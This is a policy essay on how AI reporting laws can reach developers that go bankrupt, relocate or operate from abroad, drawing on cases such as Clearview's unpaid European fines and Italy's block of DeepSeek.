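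An AI law could make a named officer responsible for a few final tasks, such as telling the regulator where every copy of the weights is, handing over the safety records, and reporting any incident the company has not yet disclosed. One person can do these even if the company has no money. Broader personal liability might discourage experienced managers from taking over a troubled developer, and it would encourage existing officers to resign early. A fair rule would punish an officer for ignoring the final tasks, without making the officer pay the company's fines.

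Large American banks already have to write plans, often called living wills, for their own failure. A developer's plan could identify who would guard the weights, which cloud companies hold copies, how customers would move to another service, and who would keep the records. It should also state how the company would pay for this work after its money ran out, and the bond would help cover those costs.

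The regulator should check that the plan would work without most of the staff. A plan that depended on the security team staying for six months without pay would be worthless. Character.AI lost more than three quarters of its employees to Disney. Those employees could keep working on the platform during the sale only because Disney agreed, according to the court filings that CNA describes.

Preserving a failed developer's safety records is the easier part of the problem. When a health-care business can't afford to store patient records, American bankruptcy law requires the trustee to try to contact patients and offer the records to federal agencies before destroying them. For AI developers, the simplest solution would be for the regulator to receive the safety records automatically. The regulator would need to protect them well, since they might describe weaknesses in models that other companies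 still use.

Model weights are harder to deal with because they may be the company's most valuable asset. Deleting them would prevent theft, but creditors would lose the money from a sale and investigators might lose evidence. If a dangerous model has no suitable buyer, an approved custodian could keep one copy of the weights offline until any investigation ends, then delete it.

A bankruptcy trustee might want to abandon model weights that cost more to guard than they would sell for. In *Midlantic* (1986), the Supreme Court held that a trustee can't abandon property in violation of a state law that protects the public from an identified hazard. That case concerned leaking barrels of toxic waste, and a judge might not see weights as the same kind of hazard. A state would have a stronger case if its law already specified how a failed developer must store or destroy its weights.

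### Duties that follow the model

Legislation could close the gap for buyers fairly simply. The version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 provided that anyone who acquired all the rights to a frontier model from its developer would be treated as the developer from then on. The 2026 amendments dropped this clause. A law could restore it and extend it to buyers that acquire only some of the rights but control the weights.

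The clause would need two additions. It should apply only to weights that are not publicly available, because otherwise a student who downloaded an open model would have to file incident reports. The buyer should also take on the seller's status as a large developer for a fixed period, perhaps three years, because a new company has no past revenue and would otherwise face only the lighter duties.

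Bankruptcy courts can let a buyer take assets "free and clear" of claims against the seller. Disney has asked for such an order covering claims by governments, according to the National Law Review. In the bankruptcy of the airline TWA, an appeals court held that this protection covered employees' discrimination claims. But in a later case about General Motors, another court distinguished inherited claims from claims based on the buyer's own conduct after the sale. A reporting law should therefore place the duty on whoever currently controls the model. A buyer that concealed an incident after the sale would then be liable for its own conduct, which an order about claims against the seller should not excuse.

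Creditors will object that these duties make the weights worth less, and they have some evidence. Before the bankruptcy, Character.AI's investment banker approached 28 possible buyers, who consistently said that the company's lawsuits and regulatory problems stood in the way of a deal. But those buyers feared the cost of past conduct, while the duty proposed here concerns only the future. A regulator would probably want to know about a buyer that would pay less because it had to report a theft of the weights.

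## Firms that relocate or serve customers from abroad

A solvent developer may also try to escape a reporting law by leaving the jurisdiction. It can reincorporate elsewhere, which is mostly paperwork, move its staff and computers, or stop serving customers there. The effect of each move depends on what the law bases its duties on.

| Move | Duty based on where the company has offices | Duty based on where it develops the model | Duty based on where it offers the model |
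| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Change the place of incorporation | Remains | Remains | Remains |
| Move staff and computers | Ends | Ends for new work | Remains |
| Give up customers | Remains | Remains | Ends |

Reincorporating is the cheapest way for a firm to relocate, but it does the least to free the firm from regulation. Tesla changed its state of incorporation from Delaware to Texas in 2024 without moving its factories or customers. The change affected which state's law governs disputes between its directors and shareholders, but not the rules for selling a car. Similarly, an AI developer that reincorporated in Nevada or Singapore would still be subject to a law that applies based on where it works or sells.

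### What it takes to leave New York

The New York State Senate text applies the filing condition to a large developer that develops, deploys or operates a frontier model "in whole or in part in New York state". If a developer moves its headquarters from Manhattan to Austin but leaves forty engineers behind to work on its next model, it still develops the model partly in New York. If it closes that office too but keeps selling to New Yorkers, it still deploys the model there. To escape the condition, it has to both move the work and give up its New York customers.

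A developer can more easily avoid New York's law for a model it never sells. If a company trains a model in Texas and only its employees there use it, the law does not seem to cover that model, even if the company sells other models to New Yorkers. Moving research out of the state could therefore deprive DIGIT of information about internal models. But the law might apply if even one employee used the model in New York.

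The section also doesn't specify what happens when a developer blocks New York users but some get in anyway, for example by using a virtual private network (VPN) to appear to be somewhere else. A court would probably ask whether the developer had made a serious effort to keep New Yorkers out.

A company that has left New York may still owe fines for what it did before leaving. American states must generally honour each other's court judgments, but courts have long made an exception for penalties owed to a state. If the company no longer had property in New York, it could use that exception to resist payment in Texas.

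### One state's power over work done in another

A developer in Texas might object that New York has no authority to regulate it. The Supreme Court made this argument much harder to win in *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023). California had banned the sale of pork from the offspring of sows kept in very small pens. Nearly all the pork Californians eat comes from other states, so farmers elsewhere would bear most of the cost. The producers argued that a state may not pass a law whose practical effect is to control how businesses operate outside its borders.

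All nine justices rejected a general rule of that kind. The Court said that its earlier decisions against state laws had mostly concerned states that favoured their own businesses. Four justices would still have let the producers go ahead with a claim that the burden on interstate trade outweighed the benefit to California.

New York is in a fairly strong position under *Ross*. Its law treats a developer in Texas the same as one in Manhattan, and filing a list of owners is a much smaller burden than rebuilding a barn. But the Court distinguished laws that directly regulate transactions with no connection to the state, which would matter if New York tried to require reports on models that only Texans use. The state could argue that the company's sales of other products to New Yorkers are a sufficient connection, but that argument would be weaker than for a model sold in New York.

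### Someone to answer for a foreign developer

A regulator may have no practical way to enforce a law that applies to a foreign company, and may not even be able to deliver a letter to the company. Many laws therefore require foreign companies to appoint a person or firm inside the jurisdiction to represent them. Friedl (2025) finds this duty in several EU laws, including those on personal data, online platforms and medical devices.

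Under the EU's AI Act, a provider from outside the EU must appoint an authorised representative before it puts a general-purpose model on the market, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 54 Authorised Representatives of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models* sets out. The provider must make the appointment in writing, and the representative must be established in the EU. Article 54, reproduced by artificialintelligenceact.eu, also lets the AI Office address the representative "in addition to or instead of the provider", so the representative has to be able to answer questions as well as pass on correspondence.

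If the representative has reason to think that the provider is breaking its duties under the Act, it must resign and immediately tell the AI Office why. This gives officials a warning from someone who has dealt with the company directly, but it leaves them without a contact when they need one, until the provider appoints a replacement. A representative that depends on the provider's fees may also be slow to conclude that the provider is breaking its duties.

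A provider outside the EU breaks the EU AI Act if it offers its model there without appointing an authorised representative. The European Commission can then demand that it appoint one, fine it, and ultimately withdraw the model. The Commission can question a representative but can't collect the fine from it, because any fine falls on the provider.

South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires foreign companies above certain sizes to appoint a domestic representative. If the representative breaks the law in that role, the act treats the foreign company as the offender. A company that fails to appoint one faces a fine of up to 30 million won (about $20,000), but the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. A large developer would owe the same amount after about three weeks of New York's daily fine.

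*The Republic Unifying Meritocratic Performance Advancing Machine intelligence*, a 2026 draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn, would require a foreign developer to name an agent in the United States who could receive legal papers on its behalf. Without one, the developer could not deploy any covered product in the country, and the Attorney General could ask a court for an injunction. The agent would have to accept the role in writing, the developer would have 15 days to report a change, and a public registry would list the agents.

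The draft requires the agent to be a "permanent resident of the United States". That phrase normally describes a foreigner with the right to live there, although Blackburn presumably meant to include citizens. The agent's role is narrower than in the EU, because the agent would only have to receive papers, not hold records or answer an official's questions.

An injunction can matter even against a foreign company with no American staff, because federal courts can also bind people who knowingly help a defendant disobey an order. An American cloud company that kept selling the foreign company's model after learning of the injunction would be taking a legal risk.

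Under another part of Blackburn's draft, an American business that deploys a model could be liable for harm the model causes if the developer is insolvent or outside the court's jurisdiction. The business's liability would match the developer's, and it could then try to recover the money from the developer. This gives businesses a reason to check who is responsible for a foreign model before they use it, though a small company might not be able to judge that or afford the damages. The rule covers harm to users and would not penalize a developer for a missing safety report.

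In New York, a foreign developer must give DIGIT the addresses of its headquarters and any New York offices and name three contacts, but section 1428 doesn't require any of the contacts to be in the United States. DIGIT may be able to fix this without new legislation, since the section lets it decide what further information a disclosure statement must contain.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, a New York company, collects photographs of faces from the internet and lets police forces search them. It claims to have more than 60 billion images. Data protection authorities in several European countries found that it had no legal basis for processing their residents' faces and ordered it to stop and delete the data.

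| Country | Penalty | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Greece | €20 million in 2022 | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| Italy | €20 million in 2022 | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| France | €20 million in 2022, then €5.2 million for failing to comply | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| Netherlands | €30.5 million in 2024 | Unpaid in April 2025 |
| United Kingdom | £7.5 million in 2022 | Clearview appealed |

The four EU countries' penalties against Clearview total €95.7 million. The company had not paid "a single euro" when journalists investigated it in April 2025, according to Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025). The threat of a rising fine had little effect in France. The regulator threatened €100,000 for each day of delay, then imposed a second penalty of €5.2 million after receiving no proof of compliance, according to IAPP's *CNIL orders additional 5.2M euro fine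 against Clearview AI*.

The Greek authorities had trouble even delivering their decision to Clearview. They sent it through the foreign ministry to the consulate in New York, which reported in September 2024 that nobody from the company had come to receive it. Clearview had never appointed the representative that EU data law requires. It says it has no office or customers in the EU and does nothing that would make that law apply to it.

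No treaty requires American courts to collect these fines. According to Solomon, a 2021 study for the EU's data protection authorities warned that many countries do not recognize foreign administrative penalties. Greek officials told the journalists they had chosen the maximum fine for its symbolic value and did not expect to collect it.

A fine can go unpaid even when the company is within the regulator's reach. Ireland's regulator has imposed about €4.5 billion in data protection fines and received barely €20 million, less than 0.5%, according to The Irish Times' *Why it may take years for Google to pay* (2026). Companies such as Google have large businesses in Ireland, so the regulator has a way to collect, but it is slow because fines only become payable once a court confirms them. Greece, by contrast, has found no way to collect.

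The Dutch regulator then turned to people it could reach. It warned that Dutch organizations using Clearview could expect "hefty fines" and began to examine whether Clearview's directors were personally liable, according to Privacy Laws & Business' *Netherlands’ DPA fines Clearview AI €30.5 million*. Threatening customers is a sensible way to keep a product out of a country, but it doesn't stop Clearview from collecting images of Dutch people's faces, which it can do without Dutch customers.

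In October 2025 the Austrian digital rights group noyb filed a criminal complaint against Clearview and its managers. A prosecutor can use methods that a data protection authority lacks, and the managers could be arrested if they travelled to Europe, which might worry them more than a fine on the company. But criminal charges are a severe response to a reporting failure, and would be hard to justify unless a manager had knowingly hidden a serious danger.

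Clearview contested its fine only in the United Kingdom. It won in 2023, when a tribunal ruled that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but much of that ruling was overturned in October 2025. The Court of Appeal heard the case a year later. The judges had to consider whether Clearview itself monitors people in Britain, whether its work relates to monitoring by its clients, and whether it is exempt because those clients are foreign governments (Rijo, 2026, *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine*). Clearview says that its technology does not monitor behaviour and that an order to delete data could end its business (Burt, 2026, *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring*).

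The British case concerns a basis for jurisdiction that the American AI laws do not use. Data protection law can apply to a foreign company because of what the company does to residents, even if it sells them nothing. An AI law could similarly require a report from any developer whose agents break into a computer in the state. Such a requirement would cover a foreign laboratory with no local customers, but the state could have as much trouble enforcing it as Greece has had with Clearview.

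### What stayed available after Italy blocked DeepSeek

DeepSeek was an easier target for Italy because the Chinese company's chatbot had Italian users. On 28 January 2025, the Garante asked the companies behind the chatbot for information and gave them 20 days to reply. According to the Garante's *Intelligenza artificiale* (2025), they answered two days later that they did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to them. The Garante issued its order the same day.

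The app was gone from Apple's and Google's Italian stores by 29 January, according to ThePrint, so the order cannot have caused its removal. The companies told the Garante that they had removed it themselves, according to Bird & Bird's *The Garante imposes a definitive limitation*. The Garante's questions may have prompted the removal. But people who had already installed the app could still use it, and the website still worked.

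DeepSeek's site was still working in Italy weeks after the Garante's order, when Longo's *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* described the regulator's attempts to enforce the order. The Garante had written to an association of internet providers to point out the violation, but it had no legal power to make them block the site. Italian law does give officials that power over sites offering illegal gambling or pirated football. The association said it was open to discussion but did not block the site.

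OpenAI blocked Italian users itself in 2023, then met the Garante's conditions so that it could return. DeepSeek denied that it operated in Italy, which suggests that it cared less about staying there. Exclusion is therefore a strong sanction against a company that values the market, but it has little effect on one that will serve the market anyway.

Even a power to block websites would not have stopped all access to DeepSeek in Italy. Users can get around a national block with a VPN, and DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main model, so an Italian company could download them and run the model on its own computers. Local use would have resolved the Garante's concern, because no personal data would have gone to China, but it would not have addressed a regulator's concerns about what the model could do.

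### Threats to leave and actual departures

Companies have threatened to leave a jurisdiction more often than they have done so. In May 2023 Sam Altman told reporters in London that OpenAI would try to comply with the EU's planned AI Act but might stop operating in the EU if it could not. Within days he wrote that the company had no plans to leave. In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed moving out of California, whose attorney general was reviewing the company's restructuring. OpenAI denied having such plans, and the next month the attorney general announced that the company had committed to stay.

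A rough calculation suggests why few companies would leave New York to avoid filing reports. Suppose a developer has $500 million in annual revenue, 6 percent of it from New York. Leaving would mean losing $30 million in sales a year. Suppose also that New York's reports cost $5 million a year, which seems high given how closely they match California's. The developer would still do better to stay if its New York sales brought in more than $5 million in profit before that expense. A threat to leave can still influence legislators, because they cannot see the company's accounts.

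Some companies have withheld a single product from a market, which is much cheaper than leaving the market entirely. Google launched its chatbot Bard in about 180 countries in May 2023 but left out the EU. Ireland's regulator said in June that it had not yet seen Google's assessment of the risks to personal data. Google launched Bard in the EU in July, after making changes. In 2024 Meta declined to release in the EU its new Llama models that could interpret images, and blamed unpredictable regulation, but it kept running Facebook and Instagram there.

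Bard's delay is some evidence that a regulator can get documents from a company that is waiting to launch. Europeans went without Bard for about two months, and Google did not lose any existing European users. Meta's decision did more harm, because European developers could not use the models on the same terms as their competitors elsewhere. Both disputes mainly concerned personal data, so they are weak evidence about whether a company would withhold a model to avoid reporting on catastrophic risk.

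Manus is a clearer case of relocation. Its Chinese founders built an AI agent, and in 2025 they moved the company's headquarters from China to Singapore and cut most of the Beijing staff. That December, Meta agreed to buy the company for more than $2 billion. In January 2026, China's commerce ministry said it would examine whether the deal complied with Chinese rules on exports and foreign investment. In April, Chinese officials prohibited the acquisition and told the parties to undo it.

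China could still act after Manus moved its headquarters because the founders were Chinese citizens and had developed much of the technology in China. A US state would have far less power over a developer that left, since it doesn't control exports or passports. The federal government has some of these powers, but if it used them against departing companies, founders who expect to be prevented from leaving may start their next company elsewhere.

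Manus is also an imperfect comparison. It relied on other companies' models and did not train a frontier model. It had several possible reasons to move, including access to American investors and technology, and nothing suggests that it moved to avoid a safety report.

### Models that anyone can download

A developer that publishes its weights may not need customers in the jurisdiction. If it earns nothing there, officials cannot punish it by blocking its sales. They also cannot recall copies that people have already downloaded.

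Officials have the most influence over an open model before its weights are published. A transparency report due at release is worth more for an open model than for a closed one, because the developer of a closed model can still change it or switch it off after learning of a fault. For an open model, a law could require the report 30 days before the weights are published. That would give officials time to object, but it would also delay researchers and small companies that rely on open models. A developer abroad with no interest in the local market could ignore the deadline.

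The EU AI Act exempts providers of open-source models from having to appoint a representative, unless the model poses a systemic risk. The Act presumes such a risk above 10^25 training operations, a tenth of New York's threshold for frontier models, so a model that meets the New York threshold would normally not be exempt. The exemption is reasonable for smaller models, because a volunteer project could hardly afford a representative in every country where someone might download its work.

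Developers also cannot report much about how other people use a published model, because they do not see the conversations and users can remove the safeguards. Incident reports would have to come from the companies that run the model, or from victims. None of the state laws requires such reports from a company that only deploys someone else's model.

### App stores, cloud companies, payments and chips

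When a foreign developer ignores an order, a government can turn to the companies that connect it to customers and suppliers.

| Point of control | What it can stop | What it misses | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| App stores | New installations | Installed apps and websites | More power for the two companies that run the main stores |
| Internet providers | Most visits to a website | Users with a VPN | A blocking system that officials could use against other sites |
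| Cloud companies | Resale of a model and rental of computers | Developers with their own data centres | Businesses lose products built on the model |
| Payment firms | Most subscriptions | Free services and cryptocurrency | Lawful businesses cut off by mistake |
| Chip exports | Some training of larger models | Models that already exist | Lost sales and conflict with other governments |

App stores are the easiest place to start enforcement because they already remove apps country by country, as they did with TikTok. But removal only prevents new installations, as Italy's experience with DeepSeek shows.

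Cloud companies matter more for businesses, which usually buy access to a model rather than an app. A bank would struggle to replace a large cloud company with an obscure foreign website. Payment firms can do little against a free chatbot. Some face-search services that Solomon's Italian partner tested already operate from places like Belize and charge in cryptocurrency, so the least scrupulous sellers would be the first to get around a payment ban.

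Export controls on chips are the most powerful tool and the least precise. The United States can use them to limit the computing power available to a foreign developer that ignores all its requests. But developers can get around the controls. Chinese developers could rent restricted chips in data centres abroad until at least November 2026, when the Commerce Department issued an interim rule to close this gap, according to Lau and colleagues. The same month, it restricted exports to Megaspeed, a Singapore company accused of helping to supply such chips to China, and to six other companies in Southeast Asia.

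American officials have also relaxed the limits for other reasons. By May 2026 the department had approved the sale of nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese buyers, though none had yet shipped. A developer could therefore expect its access to chips to depend far more on trade negotiations than on its safety reports. Export controls also take effect slowly, since a developer can keep running the models and chips it already has. They make sense against a government or company that poses a serious danger, but make almost no sense as a penalty for missing a filing deadline.

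### Help from another country's regulator

The most direct way for a regulator to reach a company abroad is to ask the authorities in the company's home country for help. The Garante has asked the FTC to help deliver its decision to Clearview. Guido Scorza, a member of the Garante, hoped an American judge could then order the company to cooperate, according to Biometric Update's *Italian regulator holds out hopes to collect fine from Clearview AI*. He also complained that he had no international convention to rely on. France reportedly approached the FTC as well.

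The FTC has little reason to prioritize helping European regulators act against Clearview. The company sells to American police and immigration officials, and the Trump administration regards many European penalties as attacks on American companies. A foreign regulator is least likely to get help when the company is useful to its own government, as frontier developers are.

Regulators in different countries could more realistically exchange information than collect each other's fines. If a developer reported an escaped model to New York but not to Brussels, officials could compare their records and ask why. They would need to trust each other with details that a hacker could use, though, and companies might write less candid reports if they expected several governments to read them.

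Regulators could also agree to recognize each other's suspensions, so that a suspended developer could not simply move its sales to another market. Exclusion would then cost the company much more, but an order based on weak evidence in one country could close several markets before any court had reviewed it. A safer agreement would only require each government to make developers on its territory answer the other governments' requests for safety information. Each government would still decide for itself whether to suspend a model.
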